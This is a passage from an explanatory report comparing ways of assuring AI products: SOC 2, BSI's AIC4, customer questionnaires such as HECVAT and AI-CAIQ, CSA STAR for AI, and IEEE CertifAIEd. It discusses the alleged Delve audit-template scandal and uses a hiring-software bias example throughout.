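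These changes would help more with transparency than with fairness. Umesh does not mention bias among the new points of focus, although an auditor could consider it under automated decisions. Points of focus are also weaker than criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's existing guidance, a company does not have to address every point as long as its controls meet the criterion. Unless the AICPA changes that, a vendor could pass without measuring results for any group. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) describes a separate assurance certification that the AICPA is working on with the company behind AIUC-1, often called a SOC 2 for AI agents.

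### AIC4: the same method with criteria for AI

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote criteria for AI in cloud services more than five years before the AICPA's proposal. Its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* is dated 2 February 2021. An independent auditor examines a provider's controls against the catalogue and writes a detailed report, which customers use in their own risk analysis. There is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets AIC4.

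AIC4 extends an older BSI catalogue for cloud security, called C5, and a customer usually needs both reports. C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, for example, and AIC4 requires it to include attacks specific to AI. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists seven subject areas:

- security and robustness
- performance and functionality
- reliability
- data quality
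- data management
- explainability
- bias

The criteria apply from development through operation. The explainability and bias criteria go beyond anything in SOC 2, though both leave much for the provider and the customer to decide. The bias row below is based on *The 7 action areas for auditing according to AIC4*, a page by Cognigy, which sells customer-service AI.

| Area | What the provider must do | What customers should learn | Who decides what is good enough |
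| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability (EX-01 and EX-02) | Analyse whether the service needs to be explainable, then take suitable measures if it does | The need, the measures and their limitations, all documented in the audit report | The provider decides on the need and the measures; the customer judges whether they suit its purpose |
| Bias | Look for bias with mathematical methods and reduce any that it finds | The weaknesses that the analysis uncovered | The customer |

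For the ranking software, the provider might decide that recruiters need reasons for each score and show them the three factors that affected it most. The auditor could ask for the analysis behind that decision, see the feature working, and check that the report discloses the feature's limits, such as that the three factors only approximate how the model works. But a provider could also conclude that recruiters need no explanation. The BSI recognises that what these criteria require in practice depends largely on the provider's own decisions, so it insists that those decisions be documented. It also considers it an open question how far explainability can be audited.

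The BSI says that it has no mandate to make statements on ethical or moral issues, so AIC4's bias criteria consider bias only where it affects information security. A face-recognition login that accepts impostors more often for one ethnic group would clearly qualify, because attackers could exploit it, but a hiring tool that ranks women too low might not, because the service could still be secure.

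Cognigy nevertheless tells readers that meeting the bias criteria leads to equal treatment of users, whatever their origin or dialect. The BSI's own description does not support that claim. Cognigy also gives "adversarial debiasing" and "prejudice remover" as examples of methods for uncovering weaknesses, but both are techniques for training a less biased model. An auditor would need a separate measurement, such as error rates by dialect, to know whether either had worked.

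It is unclear how many providers use AIC4. The BSI has no count because the catalogue is voluntary and the BSI neither chooses the auditors nor receives their reports. KPMG still promotes AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to support compliance with the EU AI Act, but the BSI has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria continues. It has since issued separate AI catalogues for finance and public administration, according to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*.

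The catalogue's age also limits its use. The BSI wrote it with image classification and ordinary language processing in mind, and reinforcement learning is not an explicit focus. Developers now routinely train chat assistants with reinforcement learning, so an auditor would have to adapt some of the criteria to assess one.

### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 and AIC4 both depend on the auditor doing the testing. In March 2026, DeepDelver alleged that auditors had not done it for hundreds of customers of Delve, a San Francisco start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other audits. Delve promised to get customers through these audits in days instead of months. It had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million.

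In December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers learned by email that a company spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was open to anyone. The sender also claimed that the reports were fraudulent. Several recipients compared notes, analysed the files and published the results under the name DeepDelver.

DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied customers with evidence as well as software, including ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and ten default risks that customers could adopt as their risk assessment. A public page describing the customer's security measures was allegedly ready to publish when the customer first logged in. According to DeepDelver, Delve also wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions, and two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's recent customers and approved the reports without genuine checks.

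DeepDelver counted 575 leaked files, made up of 494 SOC 2 reports (259 of them Type II) and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms. Some of the main findings could be explained innocently more easily than others.

| Finding | Number of reports | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same sentence about security software on staff devices, in the system description | 493 of 494 | Similar start-ups began from the same template |
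| The same ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 | The template contained the mistake |
| The same four statements that the auditor could not test a control | All 259 of Type II | Default wording that the auditor was supposed to replace |
| An auditor's opinion and test results in drafts that still lacked the customer's description and signature | "A number of" drafts | Placeholders that the auditor was supposed to replace |

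The figure most news coverage repeated, 493 of 494, is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts the reports that contain particular sentences, not how much of the remaining text matches. Those sentences also come from the system description, which the audited company writes. Start-ups that rent servers from the same few providers and use the same compliance software will often describe themselves in similar words.

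Repetition in the auditor's section is harder to explain. One of the four statements was that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported" during the engagement. The same word is missing from all 259 reports. The absence of incidents is not so strange by itself. If each company independently had a 99% chance of having no incidents during its period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99^259, or about 7%.

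The other statements are much less plausible. All 259 reports say that no customer left during the period, so the auditor could not test the deletion of a departing customer's data. Even if each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about one in 700 billion. The statement that nobody made significant changes to key staff or their roles is similarly hard to believe of hundreds of start-ups.

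The strangest statement is about insurance. Every Type II report lists a control requiring the company to hold insurance against cyber incidents, and states that the auditor could not test it because no incidents occurred. But an auditor can test this control at any time by asking to see the policy.

These patterns strongly suggest that the conclusions came from a template, but they do not show what the auditors did with it. Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts. If an auditor later ran the tests and replaced the default text, the drafts would be careless but not fraudulent. DeepDelver says that the auditors signed essentially the same text, and that each draft already contained an audit firm's licence number. The auditors' working papers would help settle the question, because they should contain the samples, screenshots and notes behind each result.

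DeepDelver's account also deserves some caution, because its authors are anonymous, unhappy customers who may want to shift blame onto Delve. But the lead author admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when false answers went to a buyer, which people inventing a story would have little reason to include.

### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve denies the allegations. Around the new year, its chief executive emailed customers to say that the claims were false and that their audit reports were still valid. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve later said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what critics called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. It also said that customers can choose their own auditors.

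Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving from Delve to rival platforms. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, had "parted ways" with the company, according to UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. On 4 April, Delve said that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had kept it from commenting earlier, according to an Economic Times report that Infinity Compliance reposted. It is unclear from that wording who was investigating, or whether anyone was examining the audits as well as the leak.

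The allegations were still unproven in late May, as Chio (2026) notes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Neither Chio nor IANS mentions an official investigation of Delve. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* refers to a class action, but WeMoral is not an established news outlet, and a court record would be better evidence.

In February 2026, before the allegations appeared, the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, published a warning that high-volume SOC work could compromise quality and objectivity. The AICPA responded to the allegations in May, without naming Delve, by issuing an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that the work does not meet professional standards if a firm's reports,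 risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because it did not tailor them to each client. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early.

### Vendors choose and pay their auditors

If DeepDelver is right, several safeguards failed together, starting with the auditors' independence. Professional rules forbid auditors from taking over management's responsibilities or acting as the client's advocate, and require them to design the tests and draw the conclusions themselves. A firm that signed Delve's conclusions without doing this work would have broken those rules.

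Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company that wants a clean report selects and pays them, while the buyers who will rely on the report do neither. If an auditor takes months and finds many exceptions, the client has less to show its customers and can hire someone else next year. Certification bodies for ISO standards have the same conflict, but an accreditation body watches them work.

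Compliance platforms make the conflict worse. An audit firm that gets most of its clients from one platform may depend on the platform more than on any single client. The platform wants fast, clean reports because it has promised them to its customers. Independence rules focus on the auditor's relationship with the company it audits, so they are less suited to this arrangement. The AICPA has acknowledged part of the problem. Its vice president for ethics says that some firms rely too heavily on these platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require.

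DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve illustrates the price pressure. It says Delve cut its SOC 2 offer from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor, then added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, for the same price. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay only $30 an hour and leave nothing for an auditor. DeepDelver says Delve ran only an automated scan. Companies that later rely on such a report would not normally know what it cost.

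Auditors have reasons to be strict, because a firm that issues a false report can lose its licence and be sued. For a large firm with a good reputation, that risk far outweighs one client's fee, but a small firm that sells cheap reports in bulk has less of a reputation to lose.

Buyers could commission the audits themselves, but a vendor with 500 customers can't host 500 audits, and if one buyer paid for an audit, the other 499 could get useful information for free. An industry body could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors, so vendors couldn't shop around. But vendors have little reason to accept an auditor they didn't choose while buyers accept the reports they already have.

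### Why peer review and licensing could miss it

Peer review is the profession's main check on SOC 2 auditors. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that firms in its programme must have a review every three years. Some states make peer review compulsory. New York ended its exemption for small firms in 2017, according to the state's education department (NYSED, 2026).

Reviews of the firms that sign SOC 2 reports are three years apart, but buyers generally expect a report from the past year, so a report can go out of date before anyone reviews the firm that signed it. The firm under review also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest as a company choosing and paying its auditor.

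A reviewer may also read too few reports to notice copying. A single report from a good template can seem thorough, and the AICPA now says that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a reviewer sees signs of higher risk, such as implausibly short timelines, it suggests steps that include comparing several examinations, often about five, from different partners. That would quickly expose a firm whose reports are nearly all identical, but it would work less well against a firm that used a template for one report in ten. Five reports chosen at random from that firm would include two or more copies, the minimum needed to spot the repetition, only about 8% of the time.

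If reviewers find that a firm's work falls short, the firm may have to change its quality controls or have outsiders check its completed work. The AICPA also runs "enhanced oversight", in which a specialist re-examines a reviewer's conclusion about a particular file. Both measures could improve later reports, but buyers who had already relied on a bad report would need another way to find out that it was bad.

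SOC 2 has no accreditation bodies like those that oversee ISO certifiers. State boards license accounting firms, but a licence does not show how well a firm examines software companies. IANS advises buyers to check an auditor's "AICPA accreditation status", but it is more useful to ask for the firm's licence and latest peer review report. IANS also recommends asking whether the auditor has a physical presence in the US, how many clients it audits a year, and whether it has a business relationship with the vendor's compliance platform. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's supposedly US-based auditors were firms in India working through US companies with little more than a mailing address.

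### What buyers could have noticed

A careful reader of one report could have found warning signs. The insurance control did not match its result, and some descriptions of the company's technology were so vague that they would fit almost any business. But only someone with two or more reports could have seen that the auditor's conclusions were the same, and most people never have two to compare because the reports are confidential. A large company with hundreds of software suppliers does have enough reports to compare, and its staff could search every SOC 2 report on file for identical test results at very little cost.

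Many buyers don't read the reports. DeepDelver says quite a few large companies ignored its author's report and just ticked a box. Chio argues that buyers ask whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report when they should ask whether the vendor does what the report claims. Chio runs Coverbase, which sells software for assessing vendors, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In *The Delve Scandal* (2026), lawyers at Jackson Lewis also warn companies against treating the report as a box to tick.

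Asking for the underlying evidence seems to be more effective. IANS suggests that companies pick five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each, and a buyer could ask a vendor to do the same. According to DeepDelver, some buyers asked one Delve customer for its penetration test report and latest risk assessment. The company had no penetration test report, and its only risk assessment was Delve's ready-made one. It lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. Until then, it had answered buyers' security questionnaires with Delve's software, which filled in about 70% of the answers from the same inaccurate policies.

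## Customer questionnaires and how they differ from audits

A customer questionnaire is a list of questions that a buyer asks a vendor to answer about itself before purchase. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the vendor's answers are a first-party declaration and the buyer's review of them is a second-party assessment. No independent body takes part unless the buyer also asks for a certificate or an auditor's report.

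Some buyers write their own questions, while others use a standard questionnaire so that a vendor can answer once and send the same answers to every customer. Colleges and universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), published by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes a questionnaire specifically for AI, the AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ).

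### From the first question to the contract

Suppose a university wants to use the applicant-ranking software from the earlier examples to hire its own staff. It asks the vendor for a completed HECVAT spreadsheet. Vendors often have one ready, and the University of Massachusetts encourages its suppliers to keep a copy on file because that speeds up the contract.

The vendor first answers eight questions about the product, which determine what else it has to fill in. The AI questions appear only if the product uses AI or will do so within 12 months, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these assessments. A vendor that answers "no" to an AI question has to explain what it does instead.

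EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes how the toolkit scores vendors. The volunteers who wrote the questions chose a "compliant response" for each, and an answer that matches it raises the vendor's score. Questions marked as critical count most. The university can change the preferred answer or the weight of any question, leave out categories that don't apply, and mark some questions as non-negotiable. University staff have to judge descriptive answers themselves before those count towards the score.

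If an answer is incomplete, the reviewer writes a note next to it in the vendor's part of the spreadsheet and sends the file back. The vendor then adds the missing information.

EDUCAUSE says that many institutions read HECVAT scores much like course grades, which makes them look more objective than they are. Socrative, which makes software for classroom quizzes, publishes its own scores of 89% overall, 92% on the critical questions and 83% on privacy. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* explains that the spreadsheet generates these figures from Socrative's responses. A university with different priorities could get different scores from the same answers, and an answer earns the same points whether or not it is true.

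As a last step, the university can attach the answers to the contract and have the vendor promise that they are true and will stay true. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends checking whether a buyer's contracts with AI vendors have clear liability terms, and whether vendors have to show evidence that they have fixed problems. The university has the most influence before it signs, when it can still refuse to buy.

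### What the questions cover

HECVAT has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI. The AI-CAIQ has 320, according to the audit firm Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the AI-CAIQ's questions follow the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 control objectives in 18 areas. Both questionnaires are mainly about security.

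Some universities add their own questions. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) collects information for the university's Data Ethics Committee, which reviews proposed uses of AI. The table compares all three questionnaires. The HECVAT column is based on SaltyCloud's summary, and the AI-CAIQ column is based on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which gives the controls behind the questions.

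| Subject | HECVAT | AI-CAIQ | Purdue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias testing | "Bias controls" in the overview, but no bias test in the detailed list | Regular evaluation of models and data for bias and fairness | Results for subgroups; fairness audits; steps to reduce bias |
| Training data | Sources, licences and checks; whether customers' data influence the model; whether the vendor can remove sensitive data | Records of where data came from and how the company processed them | Size, quality and origin of the data; licences; demographic coverage |
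| Explanation | Nothing in the detailed list on explaining individual results | How explainable the service needs to be, how explainable it is, and any exceptions | Known limitations and unsuitable uses, but no question on explaining individual results |
| Disclosure | What the AI does; the vendor's public AI policies | Fairness findings and limitations, reported to customers | User guides; plain-language warnings; notices that distinguish AI from humans |

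If SaltyCloud's list is complete, a university could score the ranking software on all 32 AI questions without learning whether the vendor has ever compared the software's results for women and men.

The AI Controls Matrix addresses bias directly in control GRC-11. The CSA's guidelines direct auditors to look for a written framework for evaluating bias, training data that reflect the relevant groups, fairness goals in the model's design, validated measuring tools, and regular reports to customers. For explainability, the guidelines call for explanations that non-technical users can understand and suggest methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result. But GRC-11 has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because it leaves the choice of metric open and sets no limit on the gap between groups.

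A vendor filling in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) does not have to produce everything an auditor would look for, but the questionnaire describes a section where the vendor justifies its answers and provides evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union sends its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) to its own suppliers. The form has columns for "Yes", "No" and "N/A" and asks vendors to indicate what evidence exists, so a vendor could comply by naming a bias report without attaching it.

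Purdue asks for more detail and gives vendors a weak and a strong sample answer to every question. The weak answer on bias is that the developer removed it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's responses, "so it treats all users equally". In the strong answer, the vendor of a technical support chatbot admits that the underlying model has known gender biases, then reports that it audited 100 interactions and found no significant difference between queries in standard and nonstandard English.

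The strong answer is much better, but it is still weak evidence. Suppose the chatbot handled 90% of standard queries well and 80% of nonstandard ones. A test with 50 of each would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The test also does not measure the gender biases that the vendor admitted.

Another of Purdue's strong answers describes a failure found during testing. The tool regularly confused Asian students' ancestries, such as Japanese and Korean, so the vendor switched off all recommendations that relied heavily on national origin. A reviewer can follow up on an answer like that, for example by asking how the vendor verified that the recommendations had stopped.

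Purdue accepts SOC 2 reports, audit results and model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits) as attachments, but the vendor must cite the page or section that answers the question. This rule is sensible because a vendor could otherwise respond to a question about bias by attaching a 90-page security report that doesn't answer it.

### "Do you test your model for bias?"

The same question can lead to different findings depending on who asks it. Suppose the ranking software's vendor has a written procedure that requires a bias test before every release, but it tested nine of the 12 versions it released in the past year. In the latest test, the software recommended 30% of the men and 21% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.7.

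In a questionnaire, someone on the vendor's sales or compliance team answers "Yes" and cites the procedure. The answer is more or less true, but the university doesn't learn about the three untested releases or the gap between men and women unless it asks a follow-up question.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would read the procedure and ask for the records of some releases. An auditor who picked four of the 12 at random would have a 75% chance of finding at least one without a test. That would probably be a minor nonconformity, which would not stop the vendor from getting its certificate. The problem would not appear on the certificate the university sees.

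In a SOC 2-style examination, the vendor would list the bias test as one of its controls. The auditor would sample releases in much the same way, but would list any missing test as an exception in a report the university could read. The report might still omit the impact ratio of 0.7, because the control only requires the vendor to run the test. The vendor can also commission an audit of the bias testing itself. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* gives an auditor's opinion on a company's own testing of software that flags suspected cheating in coding tests.

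| | Questionnaire | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | SOC 2-style examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers | Vendor's sales or compliance staff | Managers and engineers, in interviews and through records | Management, in a signed assertion; staff supply the evidence |
| Who checks | The buyer, if anyone | Auditor from a certification body | Licensed accounting firm |
| Evidence seen | The answer and any attachments | Procedure, risk and impact assessments, a sample of test records | Procedure and a sample of test records, with each test and result written up |
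| Period | The day of the answer, unless the question specifies a period | Records up to the audit, then yearly surveillance | One date (Type I) or several months to a year (Type II) |
| Who may read the result | The buyer, or anyone if the vendor publishes it | Anyone may see the certificate; the audit report usually stays with the vendor | Customers, usually in confidence |
| If the answer is false | Often nothing; if the buyer finds out, a lost sale or a legal claim that depends on the contract and local law | A nonconformity; suspension or loss of the certificate in serious cases | An exception or a qualified opinion; the auditor may withdraw a report if management misled it |

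The audit and the examination are better at finding the missing tests. But only the questionnaire lets the university choose the questions, so it can ask for the latest selection rates by sex and race, with the number of applicants in each group. The vendor would then have to disclose the 0.7 figure, refuse to answer, or lie.

### Why buyers keep asking

Questionnaires can cover the buyer's own use of a product, which a general audit seldom does. The ranking software may work well for the sales jobs the vendor tested it on but badly for university research posts. Purdue asks how the vendor ensures that its service works for new groups or settings. In its example of a strong answer, a tool tested only in the engineering department must pass a new test on the humanities department's terminology and citation styles before that department starts using it.

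The Association of American Medical Colleges takes a similar approach for tools that help select applicants. AAMC (2025) suggests asking how the vendor defined and measured historical biases in its tool and how it ensures that the training data are representative. It mentions people from low-income and rural backgrounds, whom a standard test by sex and race would miss. Buyers rate the vendor from 1 (limited) to 3 (comprehensive). In the part on prediction methods, only institution-specific solutions backed by clear evidence can get the top rating.

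A questionnaire costs less than an audit. EDUCAUSE provides HECVAT free to both buyers and vendors. A buyer can also add five questions about fairness in an afternoon, whereas adding them to an international standard would take years.

Specific answers also make good contract terms. One of Purdue's sample answers is that the system pauses automatically if its error rate exceeds 5% in a week. A lawyer could put that into a contract almost unchanged, though it would need a definition of "error". The weak answer to another question, that the team works closely with the vendor to correct mistakes, would be nearly impossible to enforce. Certificates don't give the buyer terms to put in a contract this way, because the buyer has no say in what the vendor promised the certification body.

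### Unverified, repetitive and increasingly automated

The main objection to questionnaires is that nobody has to check the answers. A buyer could choose ten answers at random and ask for the evidence. If all ten were true, the buyer could be fairly confident that fewer than about a quarter of all the answers were false, since a questionnaire with 26% false answers would pass this check only 5% of the time. But a quarter of 320 answers is 80, so it makes sense to also check the few that matter most.

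Repetition is an old complaint about customer questionnaires. The Higher Education Information Security Council's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT, 2023) says that vendors often answer similar questions repeatedly, and that both sides waste time creating, answering and reviewing them. HECVAT was supposed to fix this, but it has grown to 321 questions, which would take a vendor about 27 hours at five minutes each. Universities could find completed copies in a shared index until it closed in July 2025, and vendors now send their files to each university directly. SaltyCloud presents this as an improvement because stored copies went out of date.

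Independent figures on the workload, or on how many answers are false, are hard to find. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a webinar announcement, says only that reviews can take significant time and expertise and that staff have begun exploring AI to help with them. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that the quality of self-assessments in the CSA's public registry has varied, but gives no error rate. Someone could measure accuracy by comparing a few hundred published answers with the vendors' records, if the vendors agreed.

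Vendors can now use software to write the answers. Aguardic sells a tool that drafts them from an uploaded questionnaire and a one- or two-sentence description of the vendor's AI. The draft cites relevant frameworks and describes evidence. A vendor that doesn't correct the draft against its own records could send the university a well-written account of bias tests that it never ran, much as Delve's software allegedly filled in answers from inaccurate policies.

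Buyers also have software, such as a ProcessUnity feature that reads a vendor's documents and fills in up to 209 answers for the buyer's analyst. The documents it accepts as evidence include completed questionnaires, so it may treat text that another program wrote as proof that a control exists. Software can find contradictions between a vendor's answers and its SOC 2 report, but it can't determine whether the vendor ran a bias test if every document comes from the vendor and they all agree.

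### Putting answers and certificates side by side

The CSA tries to combine the two kinds of evidence in the public registry of its Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR) programme. The registry publishes each company's level, badges and submitted documents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. Anyone, including competitors, former employees and rejected applicants, can therefore read a listed vendor's AI-CAIQ answers. Some of these readers may know whether the answers are true, a kind of scrutiny that SOC 2 reports rarely get.

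| Listing | What the vendor needs | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | A completed AI-CAIQ | Nobody outside the company |
| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | An AI-CAIQ that passes automated scoring | The CSA's software |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An AI-CAIQ that passes automated scoring, plus assurance based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 | The CSA's software and an outside auditor |

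The labels are easy to misread. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* refers to "STAR for AI Level 1 certification", although Level 1 is a self-assessment, which is only a declaration. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Level 2 when the CSA launched it in November 2025. A company can now qualify through ISO/IEC 27001 instead, so two vendors at Level 2 may have gone through different audits.

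The Valid-AI-ted badge deserves less weight than an audit. The software grades what the vendor wrote, so a vendor can raise its score by describing its controls better without changing them. Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) reports that, in the version for cloud services, CSA members could submit as often as they liked and other companies could revise and resubmit up to ten times. The vendor received the detailed scores privately, while buyers saw the badge but not the number of attempts.

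Outside certificates are harder to fake in the STAR Registry because the auditor has to submit the entry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's October guide, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). Companies can also display certificates from other schemes next to their own answers. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that these schemes now include AIUC-1.

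Microsoft accepts certificates in place of some checks on its suppliers. Under its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every enrolled supplier declares each year that it complies with Microsoft's data protection requirements. A supplier of AI systems must also either hire an independent assessor to check its compliance with the AI section of those requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A SOC 2 report may count towards the security section if it contains no qualifications from the auditor. Microsoft introduced the AI requirements in September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (2025).

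Microsoft's supplier programme has more immediate consequences than most questionnaires. A supplier has 90 days to complete its declaration. If it misses the deadline, its status turns red and Microsoft's purchasing system blocks new orders that fall under the programme. Microsoft can also ask for evidence to support particular answers, or demand an independent assessment after a data incident.

The two options for AI suppliers differ, though. An assessor checks the supplier against Microsoft's own requirements, and the supplier has to fix every problem before the assessor's letter is submitted. A certification body checks the supplier against ISO's requirements and may leave minor nonconformities open. Microsoft presumably accepts the difference because the certificate saves its suppliers a second audit, and it considers the standard a close match for the AI section of its requirements.

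Buyers who accept certificates this way still have to check what each certificate covers. Microsoft wants suppliers of online software to send an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the software in the contract, and tells them not to send one for a data centre. The university should likewise insist that any certificate offered for the ranking software covers that software.

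## IEEE CertifAIEd and Vienna's email classifier

IEEE CertifAIEd certifies individual AI products, services and systems. It therefore comes closer to showing the university that an outsider has judged the ranking software itself against a principle such as fairness, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report would not show. The Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE SA), which develops the technical standards for Wi-Fi, began work on the scheme in 2018. The scheme has four sets of criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

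The scheme had its first real test in 2021 on software that sorts customers' emails for Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility company owned by the City of Vienna. The software passed, but the panel did not assess it against the transparency or bias criteria.

### The assessor and the certifier

IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification* divides the process into four phases. In the first, enquiry, an authorised assessor meets the vendor to agree on the product, scope, budget and timetable.

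The second phase, ethical profiling, determines which criteria apply. According to IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Process*, the assessor and the vendor go through 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and fairness. For each value, they think of situations where the product could undermine or support it, and estimate how likely and how serious the effects would be. The ranking software could reject qualified women, for instance, so the bias criteria should apply to it.

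In the third phase, assessment, the vendor gathers evidence for each criterion. The assessor explains what the criteria require and comments on the evidence. The vendor then argues in a document called the "Case for Ethics" that the product meets the criteria. In the last phase, an authorised certifier reviews the case independently, writes a report with suggestions for improvement, and issues the certificate if the product meets the criteria.

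A CertifAIEd assessor both audits the product and helps the vendor strengthen its documentation, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may not suggest how to fix a problem. Vendors probably need that help, because few have had to prove that a product respects dignity. But an assessor who has spent months improving a case is in a poor position to reject it, so the scheme depends heavily on the certifier. IEEE SA says that the certifier reviews the case and related material, but does not mention running the product.

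Profiling is another weak point, because the vendor has to agree to its own risk profile. A vendor will face fewer criteria if it persuades the assessor that its product can do little harm. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore also ask to see the profile.

### How the bias criteria work

IEEE publishes an outline of each set of criteria. For the *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias*, IEEE (2022) brought together volunteers from law, computer science, auditing and other fields, who held 16 workshops on what helps or hinders an organisation in preventing harmful bias. They called the factors that help "drivers" and those that hinder "inhibitors".

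The six drivers are:

- suitable governance
- a clear account of what the system does
- a good fit between the system and its context
- justified use of protected characteristics, such as sex and race
- monitoring
- the ability to correct bias when it appears

The only inhibitor is a lack of transparency about the process, such as how the vendor chose its data. Under each factor, the specification lists requirements and the evidence for them.

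All the published bias requirements are mandatory. In the companion document on transparency, 26 of the 28 requirements are mandatory, and the other two, on simulating and modelling the system's operation, are recommended.

Each requirement also has duty holders, the parties that must meet it. For the ranking software, the vendor is the developer, a consultancy might be the integrator that connects it to the university's recruitment system, and the university is the operator. A maintainer keeps it running, and a regulator enforces the law. Assigning duties to several parties is sensible because a fair product can become unfair after an employer changes its settings. But most of the bias requirements apply equally to developers, integrators, operators and maintainers, with no indication of who does what. The transparency document also makes regulators responsible for every requirement, including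 the one that lets users opt out. The parties would have to divide the work in their contracts.

A product's impact level determines how many requirements it must meet. Low-impact products must meet the fewest and medium-impact products more. High-impact products, meaning those likely to harm people's health, safety, security or welfare, must meet all of them. IEEE labels every published bias requirement "high impact" and every published transparency requirement "low impact". Taken literally, these labels would exempt a medium-impact hiring tool from all the published bias requirements. But the specification covers only the top level of a three-level hierarchy, and the more detailed criteria below it may fill this gap.

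### Evidence for fairness

The table gives four of the bias requirements, with examples of what the ranking software's vendor might submit.

| Requirement | Evidence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the product's purpose and look for systemic biases | The intended purpose and field of use; how the system works; test results against a performance threshold; where biases could arise and what might reduce them | "Ranks applicants for sales jobs", with a warning that past managers favoured men and the training data may reflect this |
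| Don't move the product to a new context without local tuning | Logs of the tuning; test results on local data; feedback channels in local languages | Results on 2,000 past applications to the university, before the software ranks any researchers |
| Justify any use of protected characteristics | Which characteristics the system uses and why; the likely consequences of leaving them out | A model that uses sex in training so that it won't penalise career breaks; selection rates with and without this step |
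| Monitor for bias and intervene when it becomes unacceptable | The triggers for intervention; the reasons for the bias thresholds; contract clauses naming who is accountable; a log of complaints | Recruiters stop using the ranking if the impact ratio stays below 0.8 for three months |

The requirement for local tests is the most useful of these to a buyer. IEEE requires a vendor with good results from sales jobs to repeat its tests when it sells the software to a university. The university would then get evidence about its own applicants, which the other audits seldom provide.

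IEEE points out that other data can be correlated with protected characteristics such as sex and race, so a system that ignores these characteristics can still be unfair. For example, a model that isn't given applicants' sex can still learn to mark them down for career breaks, which more women than men take. The vendor may need to use data on applicants' sex to find and correct this bias. IEEE's definition of algorithmic bias therefore includes deliberate adjustments that make outcomes fairer. IEEE also accepts that nobody can remove all bias and that vendors have to balance competing requirements.

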